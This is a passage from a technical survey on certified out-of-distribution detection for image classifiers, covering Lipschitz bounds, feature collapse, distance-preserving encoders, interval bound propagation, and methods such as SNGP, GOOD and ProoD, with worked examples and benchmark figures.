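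A network with a small K can have a large L, because the outlier loss contains logarithms of the probabilities, and these logarithms change very fast when a probability is close to zero.

Searching every distribution in the ball is impossible, so Wang and colleagues use a known theorem to replace this search with a separate one around each outlier. The algorithm uses ten steps of gradient ascent to search for a change to the outlier that increases the loss minus a penalty proportional to the size of the change. It adjusts the penalty to keep the average change close to ρ, then trains the network on the changed outliers.

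With known inputs as the positive group, the new method had an FPR95 of 29.7% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five collections, compared with 43.1% for Outlier Exposure. Most of the gain came from a few collections. FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers, but only from 54.3% to 49.4% on scenes. On CIFAR-10, where Outlier Exposure already had an FPR95 of 4.7%, the new method reached 2.7%.

These experiments do not confirm the theorem's explanation. The main text does not report the distance between the training outliers and the test collections, so readers cannot tell whether ρ was large enough to matter. The algorithm also changes the features inside the network rather than the pixels, and ten gradient steps may not find the worst change. The method is best understood as a theory-inspired way to improve detection.

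### Measuring distance in learned features

Changing features makes sense, because distances between them often reflect meaning better than distances between pixels. An encoder h turns an image into a list of features, and the last layers g turn these features into confidence. If the confidence computed by g has Lipschitz constant K_g, the core inequality becomes

conf(x′) ≤ conf(x) + K_g · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

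The proof of the separation theorem used no other property of distance, so the theorem also holds with feature distances. It is easiest to use when the encoder is frozen and only the last layers are trained. The distances are then fixed, so a designer can check before training whether the outliers are close to the held-out unknown inputs. If training also changes the encoder, the theorem applies to the finished network, but the designer has to measure all the distances again.

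Features from large pretrained encoders can separate some kinds of unknown images from known ones almost perfectly. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores each image by its distance to nearby CIFAR images in a frozen encoder's feature space. With either CLIP or DINOv2, two widely used encoders, AUROC was at least 99.9% on textures and 100% on faces. However, no single encoder reached 94% on all four benchmarks, and the best encoder depended on how the unknown images differed from the known ones.

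### Feature collapse

An encoder can also map an unknown input onto the features of a known one. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. In their example, two measurements, x₁ and x₂, usually lie within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁, apart from some noise. A classifier can discard x₂ without losing accuracy, but the input (1, 1000) then has the same features as (1, 0).

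Whether this is a mistake depends on what x₂ represents, which we can't tell from the labels alone. A value of 1,000 is alarming if x₂ is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to discard x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

After a collapse, the separation theorem guarantees that the detector gives the wrong answer. Suppose the training outliers are at least 4 from every known training input in feature space, K_g is 0.2 and the gap is 0.6. The common radius is then just under 1.5. Now suppose a new kind of unknown input is 0.1 from a known training input whose confidence is 0.75. The unknown input's confidence must be at least 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.73, so the detector accepts it.

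The designer will notice a collapse that affects a training outlier, because a smooth g cannot produce a large gap between nearly identical features. But a collapse that affects only kinds of input missing from the outliers does not worsen the measured gap or K_g. Test accuracy does not reveal such a collapse either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives an example of two networks with the same accuracy, only one of which has collapsed features. The only direct check is to run many kinds of held-out unknown inputs through the encoder and measure how close their features come to those of known inputs.

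*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that CenterLoss, a training method that pulls the features of each class together, made detection worse, although this might be expected to leave more empty space for unknown inputs.

### Encoders that preserve distance

A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent collapse, since an encoder that gives every image the same features has a constant of zero. Preventing it takes a lower bound as well. An encoder is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive numbers L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

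L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

The upper bound keeps similar inputs together, and the lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The ratio L₂/L₁ limits how much the encoder can distort relative distances. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) both argue that a smaller upper constant increases collapse, because it concentrates the features around their mean. That is true of absolute distances, but dividing every feature by ten makes the upper constant ten times smaller without changing relative distances, and the next layer can undo it by multiplying by ten.

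Van Amersfoort and colleagues' DUQ method encourages both bounds during training. It stores a centre for each class in feature space and measures uncertainty by the distance to the nearest centre, so it needs no outlier examples for training. A penalty keeps the length of the gradient of the summed class scores close to 1. On a small two-dimensional dataset, uncertainty rose away from the training data with this penalty, but not reliably with a penalty that only limited steepness.

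Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this result speculative, because the penalty does not rule out collapse. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere but discards x₂.

Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, obtain a proved lower bound for residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input: h(x) = x + r(x). If r has Lipschitz constant α below 1, two inputs at distance d get corrections that differ by at most αd. Their outputs are therefore between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. Over B blocks, this gives

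L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B

With ten blocks and α = 0.1, the constants are 0.35 and 2.6. With α = 0.5, they are 0.001 and 58, so distances can shrink a thousandfold and the lower bound guarantees little. A very small α preserves distances well but lets each block change its input only slightly, which limits what the network can learn.

The result also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. Most encoders reduce the number of dimensions, so they must lose some information. Liu and colleagues accept this loss, and their method, SNGP, limits the size of each layer's weights to approximately preserve distances between inputs.

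Even a perfect lower bound would have the same faults as the original distance. In the earlier example, the original 1 was 8.9 from its shifted copy but only 4 from the 7. For an encoder to bring the shifted 1 closer than the 7, L₂/L₁ must be at least 2.2. An encoder with a smaller ratio preserves pixel distances too closely to correct the error. Liu and colleagues therefore define their goal using a distance that reflects meaning, but their bound for a real image network applies to distances between lists of numbers.

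SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty at a new input grows with distance from the training features. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average distance to the training data. This definition does not quite capture the aim, because the average distance can be the same in empty space as at the training data. If half of the training inputs lie at 0 and half at 10, the average distance is 5 at both clusters and at the empty midpoint. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Popescu, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) restates the definition with squared distances, which makes the midpoint count as closer to the data than the clusters. The Gaussian process avoids this problem because it depends mainly on nearby training inputs, as the separation theorem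 does.

SNGP outperformed other single-network methods on a range of image and language tests. It is less clear which part of such methods is responsible for their performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that two-sided constraints reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. Adding a term that trains the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the reliability of these methods depends on architecture and training. None of this evidence proves an L₁ large enough to be useful for a trained image encoder.

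### Smooth scores separate no further than their features

Smoothness keeps confidence low on test outliers that are close to training outliers, but it also keeps confidence high on unknown inputs that are close to known ones. If W₁ between the features of known and unknown inputs is 0.05 and K_g is 2, their mean confidences differ by at most 0.1. If mean confidence is 0.8 on the known inputs, it must be at least 0.7 on the unknown ones, regardless of the training loss. Making the last layers smoother would reduce the maximum difference further.

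Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, study a setting where in-distribution and out-of-distribution images often have similar features. They train networks on images of a single type, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. The general look of these images doesn't help tell the classes apart, so training does not favor keeping information about it. A network trained on six classes of colon tissue had 2,048 features, but almost all of their variation lay in about five dimensions. The features of an entirely different type of image can then fall among those of the known type.

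Their Theorem 1 limits how far a nearest-neighbour score in feature space can separate known from unknown inputs. Let ε be the distance between the two groups within the few main directions, and τ the typical size of the features outside them. The theorem gives a limit of ε + 4τ², but the second term is too low for small τ. Suppose known features fill the main directions densely, and unknown features match them except for a shift of 0.1 at right angles to those directions. The distance to the nearest known features is then close to 0 for known inputs and 0.1 for unknown ones, while the stated limit is only 0.04. The error comes from applying a lemma about squared distances to an unsquared score. Since the score changes no faster than the features do, the triangle inequality gives a correct limit of ε + 2τ. This still supports the theorem's conclusion that the score cannot separate the groups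 by much when ε and τ are both small.

Yang, Kar and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the features. They also train the network to predict what remains of DINOv2's output after removing the directions that distinguish the known classes. The table compares two scores with and without this extra training, averaged over eight datasets. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much known features vary in each direction. Each figure is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones.

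| Score | Features | Images of another type | New classes of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Ordinary training | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Confidence | With DINOv2 as a guide | 42.2% | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | With DINOv2 as a guide | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | DINOv2 alone | 1.1% | 81.2% |

DINOv2 features alone are excellent for detecting a different type of image but nearly useless for detecting a new class of the same type. A designer who tested them only on different types of image would greatly overestimate how well they detect a new disease in a familiar kind of scan. Held-out unknown inputs should therefore include both new image types and new classes, with coverage reported separately for each.

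Concatenating the features of two encoders can reduce the risk of collapse. If two inputs are a distance a apart in one encoder's features and b apart in the other's, they are √(a² + b²) apart in the combined features, so an unknown input stays far from the known ones if it is far from them in either encoder's features. This lowers coverage, because a test input must now be close to an outlier in both encoders' features.

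A radius in feature space also gives no protection against small changes to the image unless the encoder has a known upper constant, L₂. If L₂ is 58, a feature radius of 1.5 contains every image within pixel distance 1.5/58, or about 0.026. Without a proven value for L₂, a change too small to see might move an unknown image from near an outlier to near a known input, where the detector is certain to accept it.

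## Bounding and enforcing the smoothness of a classifier

The formula Δ/(2K) gives a covered radius only if K is a proved upper bound on how fast confidence can change. Such a bound is easy to compute for an ordinary trained network, but it is usually so large that the radius is useless. The alternative is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known before training.

### Multiplying the layers

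A network applies its layers in turn. If the first layer stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most a, and the second by at most b, the two together stretch it by at most ab. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists the factor for each common kind of layer. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches Euclidean distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. For a plain network of such layers, the product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant for the class scores.

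The product of the layer norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one number by 3 and another by 0.5, a ReLU follows, and the second layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the other by 3. Each layer has norm 3, so the product is 9, but each number grows by a factor of at most 1.5 overall, so the true constant is 1.5. With ten such pairs of layers in a row, the product would be about 60 million times too large. The product is exact for a pair only if both layers stretch the same direction most.

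ReLU can also make the product of the layer norms a looser bound on the slope. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two layers of norm √2. The product is 2, but the slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude because only one of the two ReLUs is active at a time.

For networks with branches, Luo and colleagues multiply the constants along each path from input to output and add up the results. This sum equals the product of the bounds of successive blocks, although they describe the product as much tighter. For example, if two residual blocks have corrections with constants a and b, summing over paths gives 1 + a + b + ab, which is the same as the product (1 + a)(1 + b).

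Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard, as Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every large network. Some bounds are tighter than the product of the layers' constants, but they take more computation.

Even the simple product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to get wrong. For a convolution, the relevant norm is that of the operation on the whole image. The entries of a 3 by 3 kernel of ones have a Euclidean norm of 3, but the convolution multiplies a uniform image by 9. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, also warn that the power method, the usual way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If the estimates for ten layers are each 5% too low, the product is about 40% too low and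 the claimed radius is too large. Gram iteration, a related method, approaches the norm from above, so it avoids this error.

Sampled gradients, like sampled pairs of inputs, give only a lower bound on K. The smallest Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function is the maximum length of its gradient, and a sample can miss the steepest place. Suppose a network with 100 inputs is steep only inside a cube whose sides are half as long as those of the input space. That cube fills about 10⁻³⁰ of the volume, so a trillion random samples would almost certainly miss it. Gradient ascent searches more efficiently, but it can stop at a local maximum. Sampling is still useful for disproving a claimed K and for showing how loose a bound might be. If the product gives an upper bound of 1,000 and the steepest gradient found is 5, K lies between them.

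### From class scores to confidence

The product bounds the change in the class scores, and the softmax function then turns these into confidence. Let the scores have Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance. The derivative of pₖ with respect to its own score is pₖ(1 − pₖ), and with respect to another score zⱼ it is −pₖpⱼ. The squared length of its gradient is therefore

pₖ² [(1 − pₖ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ²] ≤ 2pₖ²(1 − pₖ)²

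because the other probabilities add up to 1 − pₖ, and their squares add up to at most (1 − pₖ)². The length is at most √2 · pₖ(1 − pₖ), which is largest at pₖ = 1/2. Confidence is the maximum of the class probabilities, so it has the same constant as they do:

K = (√2/4) · L ≈ 0.354 · L

Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the full list of softmax probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, rather than the 1 that many papers use. A single probability has a smaller constant, √2/4. *Learning with Multiclass AUC* (2021) gives √2/2 for a single probability, which is valid but twice as large as necessary.

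With L = 1 and a gap of 0.6, K is 0.354 and the common radius is just under 0.6/0.707, or about 0.85.

The same calculation gives a slightly larger radius if it uses log-odds. The constant √2/4 applies at a probability of 1/2, and elsewhere the probability changes more slowly. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), account for this because their derivative, 1/(p(1 − p)), cancels the factor p(1 − p) above. The log-odds of confidence therefore have constant √2 · L everywhere. If the lowest confidence on known training inputs is 0.75 and the highest on outliers is 0.15, their log-odds are 1.10 and −1.73. Half the difference, divided by √2, gives a common radius of 1.00 instead of 0.85, with the threshold at 0.42.

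A radius of 0.85 is still small compared with the distances between photographs. Changing every colour value in a 32 by 32 pixel image by about 0.015, or four of the 255 brightness steps, moves the image that far.

Multiplying all scores by ten would make both the gap and L ten times larger, so training has to increase the gap relative to L.

### Networks with a fixed constant

The most common design gives every layer a constant of 1, so the product is also 1. Orthogonal matrices suit this design because they preserve the length of every vector. They therefore stretch all directions equally, which removes the first source of looseness above.

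Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers.

- A penalty during training pulls each matrix towards an orthogonal one. The result is only close to orthogonal, so somebody still has to bound the final norms.
- A formula turns any matrix θ into an orthogonal one, and training adjusts θ. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 by 2 matrix, the result is always a rotation, and training only chooses the angle.
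- The training algorithm moves each matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, so it never leaves that set.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the third method. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. LipNeXt has one to two billion parameters, and its results were still improving at that size. To combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, it shifts some of the features by one position instead of using convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution acts on one channel at a time and preserves every distance, its kernel must have exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the channel and perhaps reverse its sign.

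Researchers compare these networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which it provably keeps that label within a stated radius. LipNeXt has higher ordinary and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it improves certified accuracy at Euclidean radius 1 by up to 8%.

Brau and colleagues also report that adding artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8%, and that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% on CIFAR-10. In their comparison of two networks on one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's top score was 10.2 above the next, but changing the image by about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A 1-Lipschitz network provably kept its label for changes up to 0.24.

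On ImageNet, Massena and colleagues used a 1-Lipschitz network to produce sets of possible labels. At least 90% of these sets had to contain the correct label, even if someone altered each image by up to 0.02. Even for changes this small, the sets contained 111 of the 1,000 labels on average, too many to identify the correct one. Processing each image took 0.012 seconds.

These results concern predicted labels, and a network's prediction can stay the same while its confidence on an outlier remains high. To use such a network for OOD detection, a designer would still have to train it with outliers and measure the gap.

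The Lipschitz constant must also hold in the computer's arithmetic. LipNeXt approximates the matrix exponential during training and restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the data. If 100 layers each ended with a norm of 1.001, the product would be 1.105 and the certified radius would shrink by about a tenth. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at radius 1.58, although attacks within that distance succeeded.

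### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the basis of most large models, use an operation called attention. It replaces each item in a list with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of items. In the simplest case, the items are single numbers, and the weight of xⱼ in the new value of xᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ).

For the three items 0, t and −t, the weights for the first item are equal, so its new value is 0. If the first item increases slightly, the weights shift from −t towards t, and its new value rises at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, so no single constant bounds it for every t.

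Pixel values have a limited range, so an image transformer can still have a finite constant on real images, but the known bounds on it are very large. Luo and colleagues list a bound for a single attention layer that contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of items. For an image divided into 196 patches, this factor alone is over 38,000. A later bound is tighter by a factor of about √n, which is 14 here.

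Some designs replace the products with cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses other features of transformers but not attention.

### Penalizing the gradient during training

A designer who wants to keep an ordinary architecture can instead encourage smoothness during training. Sharifi and colleagues mainly apply their gradient penalty to the energy score, S(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which should be low on known inputs and high on unknown ones. For a known training input with a score below the threshold γ, their capped radius from the third section is

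min(ε, (γ − S(x))/L_S)

where L_S is a Lipschitz constant for S within distance ε of x. For example, with S(x) = −8, γ = −5, L_S = 2 and ε = 1, the fraction is 1.5 and the radius is 1. For an outlier, the numerator is S(x) − γ.

A proved Lipschitz constant L for the class scores also holds for S, because the gradient of S with respect to the scores is the negated vector of softmax probabilities, whose Euclidean length is at most 1. A 1-Lipschitz network therefore has L_S = 1.

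Sharifi and colleagues use the gradient instead of computing L_S. They justify this by noting that a ReLU network is exactly linear in some small region around almost every input, but they do not know how large that region is. For example, ReLU(100(x − 0.01)) has zero slope at x = 0, so the penalty there is zero, yet the function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0.01 and x = 0.02.

The penalty usually improved detection. With known inputs as the positive group, adding it to training with the energy score lowered a DenseNet's FPR95 from 11.3% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.4% to 56.3% on CIFAR-100. On ten ImageNet classes, FPR95 rose from 45.2% to 47.3%, but AUROC improved from 88.6% to 90.1%. The penalty did not harm labelling. On CIFAR-10, a WRN's accuracy was 88.2% without the penalty and 89.6% with it, compared with 94.8% after ordinary training without outliers.

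The average gradient still grew during training, but more slowly than without the penalty. A designer could use the penalty to make a network smoother and then compute a proved bound for the trained network, but a lower average gradient does not ensure that this bound will be small enough.

### A Lipschitz detector for pretrained classifiers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, try to obtain guarantees without retraining the classifier. Their method detects known inputs that an attacker has altered to change the label. It is not designed for unknown inputs, because an unaltered photograph of an airplane, for example, has no original with a different, correct label.

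One part of the method has a full proof. An input's margin is its highest class score minus its second highest. Suppose an alteration of size at most ε changes the label from "cat" to "dog". Before the alteration, the cat score leads the dog score by at least the original image's margin, and afterwards it trails by at least the altered image's margin. The difference between the two scores can change by at most √2 · L · ε, so the two margins add up to at most that. A detector that flags every input with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε therefore catches every such alteration, provided L is a proved bound.

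Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on CIFAR-10 with SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network. They compared it with a rule that flags every image whose certified radius is below ε. The table gives the share of unaltered images that each rule flagged.

| ε | Margin rule | Certified-radius rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 31.5% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 58.5% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 100% |

The certified radius is the margin divided by √2 · L, so the two rules should flag the same images. The difference must come from the constants or the implementation. Zhang and colleagues attribute the figures of 35–41% at ε = 0.5 to the proved detector in their discussion, but to the approximate versions in their results. With either rule, a large certified radius means rejecting most ordinary images.

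For pretrained networks without a useful L, they estimate a local value from the input and a nearby point. They look for that point within distance ε of the input, using a search of up to ten steps that tries to change the label. In the simpler of their two detectors, the estimate cancels out of the test. The test is then q + q′ ≤ q − q′, where q is the input's margin and q′ is the original label's margin at the nearby point. This is true exactly when q′ ≤ 0, so the detector flags an input when the search finds a point where the original label no longer wins. An exhaustive search would catch every alteration, because the unaltered image is such a point, but a ten-step search can miss it.

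On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, both approximate detectors caught all the attacks in the main test, but they also flagged about 15% of unaltered images at ε = 0.05 and 93% at ε = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues count between 62% and 83% of the attacks as certified, meaning that the local estimate was high enough for the proof to apply. Checking this requires the original image, which the researchers had but a deployed detector would not. When they designed attacks against the detector itself, the certified share at ε = 0.1 fell from about 75% to 9%, although the detectors still caught every attack. A more cautious local estimate raised the certified share to at least 78%.

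### Smoothness against fit

The bound K ≥ Δ/D from the third section means that a classifier cannot achieve the required confidence gap if K is too small. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network must give a known image confidence 0.82 and an outlier confidence 0.10. The log-odds differ by 3.71 and can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the two images must be at least 2.6 apart. If they are only 1 apart, their confidences can differ by at most 0.34.

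The designer can adjust this trade-off through the loss. Brau and colleagues describe a cross-entropy loss that first subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, then divides all scores by a temperature. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

Some 1-Lipschitz networks, if large enough, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired, so the architecture itself need not be what prevents a good fit. But Hu and colleagues note that Lipschitz networks often fail to fit even CIFAR-100 well.

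One theoretical reason why size matters is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). It concerns functions that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. For n training examples with d dimensions and a function with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must, with high probability, be at least about

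√(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Distances here are on a scale where typical inputs are about one unit apart.

The proof compares the probability that a smooth function fits noise with the number of functions available. A fixed function with constant L matches the noise in n labels with probability roughly exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

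The theorem assumes that the labels contain noise and that error is measured as average squared error. The parameters must not be extremely large, and the function must change smoothly as they change. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is close to its average on nearly all inputs. Gaussian data satisfy this condition, but nobody has proved it for photographs.

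Memorising n labels takes about n parameters, but memorising them smoothly takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. With the 2.2 million parameters of WRN-40-2, the formula gives a constant of about 8. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, nd is about 190 billion, far more parameters than LipNeXt has. These figures are rough guides, since real images probably have far fewer effective dimensions than pixels, which would reduce the required network size. The law also gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a large network can still be very steep.

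The law does not rule out a small smooth network when the labels have no noise and the known inputs lie far from the outliers. The distance-based function g from the third section reaches the smallest possible constant, but it has to store every training input. This takes nd numbers for n inputs in total, the same size as in the law.

Limiting memorisation can help when the uncertainty set contains unlabelled known inputs. As the third section showed, a small K keeps confidence high on those that lie close to labelled ones. To lower its confidence there, the classifier would have to memorise which images had labels. This resembles fitting noise, although the theorem does not directly cover the cross-entropy loss.

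## Certifying low confidence around a given outlier

A global Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, even if the network is almost flat around the outliers. To limit confidence near a particular outlier, we can instead bound the network's outputs over a small ball around it. This gives an upper limit on confidence for every input in the ball, however steep the network is elsewhere.

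### Passing intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation starts from the range of each input value. In the maximum norm, a ball of radius 0.1 around the input (0.5, 0.2) lets the first value range from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. A first-layer neuron with weights (1, −2) computes x₁ − 2x₂. Its smallest value is 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2 and its largest is 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. After ReLU, the neuron's output lies in [0, 0.4].

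Each later layer repeats this step with the ranges from the layer before. For a neuron with weights wᵢ and offset b, whose inputs lie between lᵢ and uᵢ,

largest value = b + Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive weights) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative weights)

Swapping lᵢ and uᵢ gives the smallest value. Bounding the whole ball takes about twice as much computation as running the network on one image.

The ranges are always valid, but they can be too wide because the calculation treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose a second neuron computes x₁ − x₂, which lies in [0.1, 0.5], and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.3 to 0.5, but the true range is 0.1 to 0.3 because the first neuron reaches 0.4 only where the second reaches 0.5.

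This excess tends to build up from layer to layer. Methods that track linear relations between neurons give tighter bounds, as *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) notes. Bitterwolf and colleagues use intervals anyway, because the tighter methods are hard to apply to large networks and training a network to have narrow intervals can make the bounds quite tight.

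Confidence depends on the differences between class scores, and bounding each score separately at the last layer ignores how the scores vary together. For example, if one score is h and another is h − 0.5, where h can be anything from 0 to 10, the separate ranges allow a difference of up to 10.5. Subtracting the two scores' weights before applying the intervals gives the exact difference, 0.5.

If no class score can exceed another by more than a anywhere in the ball, then

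confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (C − 1)e^(−a))

With ten classes and a = 0.97, this is 22.7%, the same ceiling as for the chimpanzee photograph in the first section.

### Training for a low ceiling

For a network trained in the usual way, or with Outlier Exposure, these ceilings are too high to prove anything. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore put the ceiling into the training loss. They call the method GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection. Known images contribute the usual cross-entropy, and each outlier contributes

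log(a²/2 + 1)

where a is now the computed upper bound on the largest score difference in the ball around that outlier. The logarithm is there because a can be enormous at first. If a is 1,000, then a²/2 is 500,000, which would swamp the loss on known images, but its logarithm is only about 13. When a is small, the term is close to a²/2 and continues to push the scores together. Training also starts with a small radius and a small weight on this term, and increases both slowly.

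The outliers were 50 million of the Tiny Images, so the network usually trained on each one only once. Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the CIFAR images from this collection, but it still contained other pictures of cats, dogs and the remaining CIFAR-10 classes. Training for low confidence throughout a ball around a picture of a dog also lowers confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. To limit this effect, they sort the outliers in each batch by loss and apply the worst-case term only to a chosen share with the lowest losses. For the rest, they set the radius in that term to zero, which penalizes high confidence only on the image itself. The share is 80% in GOOD80, or 102 of the 128 outliers in a batch, and 100% in GOOD100.

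To evaluate a network, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute its AUROC three times. All three calculations use the network's ordinary confidence on known images. For unknown images, the first uses the ordinary confidence, the second uses the highest confidence that a search finds in the ball around each image, and the third, called the guaranteed AUROC, uses the proved upper bound on confidence in that ball.

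| Known images and radius | Unknown images | Network | Unaltered | After search | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| House numbers, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD100 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Clothing | GOOD100 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
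| MNIST digits, 0.3 | Letters | GOOD100 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

The search gives an upper bound on the true worst-case figure because it may miss the worst alteration, and the guarantee gives a lower bound because its intervals may be too wide. The true worst case for GOOD80 on CIFAR-100 is therefore between 42.3% and 48.2%, apart from sampling error in the search, which covered only 1,000 of the unknown images. For Outlier Exposure, it is at most about 11.0%. GOOD80 is provably better in the worst case, although Outlier Exposure is better on unaltered images.

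A guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% means that in at least 42.3% of pairs of a known and an unknown image, the known image has higher confidence, however the unknown one is changed within the radius. Comparing this figure with the 50% expected from guessing is misleading, because the calculation gives every unknown image the highest confidence that the bound allows and leaves the known images unchanged.

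For letters, the AUROC was 99.0% on unaltered images, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% when each pixel could change by 0.3. The network had learned only digits, with photographs as outliers, and had never seen a letter. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 87.9% on letters for Outlier Exposure. An AUROC of 99.0% is about as good as possible, since some letters look exactly like digits. The guaranteed 3.3% means that almost nothing is proved for changes of up to 0.3, which allow a white stroke to fade to 0.7 and a black background to brighten to 0.3. The search for such changes lowered the AUROC only to 53.8%, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 53.8% and 3.3% comes from loose intervals and how much from alterations that the search missed.

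GOOD80 labelled 90.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 90.7% for an Outlier Exposure network of similar design. Certifying labels with intervals lowers accuracy far more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71.2% for a network trained to keep its labels unchanged within a radius of about 0.008. GOOD probably loses less accuracy because it requires flat outputs only around outliers, so the network's outputs can still change quickly between a cat and a dog. GOOD's main drawback is that it restricts the network's design, because interval bounds become loose in deep networks. Deeper networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10.

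### A separate certified discriminator

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this restriction by splitting the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that x is a known input. An ordinary deep classifier gives class probabilities p̃ₖ(x) on the assumption that it is. Their method, ProoD, combines them as

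pₖ(x) = q(x) · p̃ₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/C

If the discriminator is sure that x is unknown, every class gets probability 1/C. Since p̃ₖ(x) is never above 1,

confidence ≤ 1/C + ((C − 1)/C) · q

where q is now an upper bound on the discriminator's output over the ball. With ten classes and q = 0.2, confidence stays below 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, even if an alteration makes the classifier completely certain of a wrong class.

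Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, and it has a single output. GOOD has to bound the difference between every pair of class scores, which means almost 10,000 bounds for 100 classes. When Meinke and colleagues trained GOOD on CIFAR-100 with the original settings, accuracy stayed below 25%.

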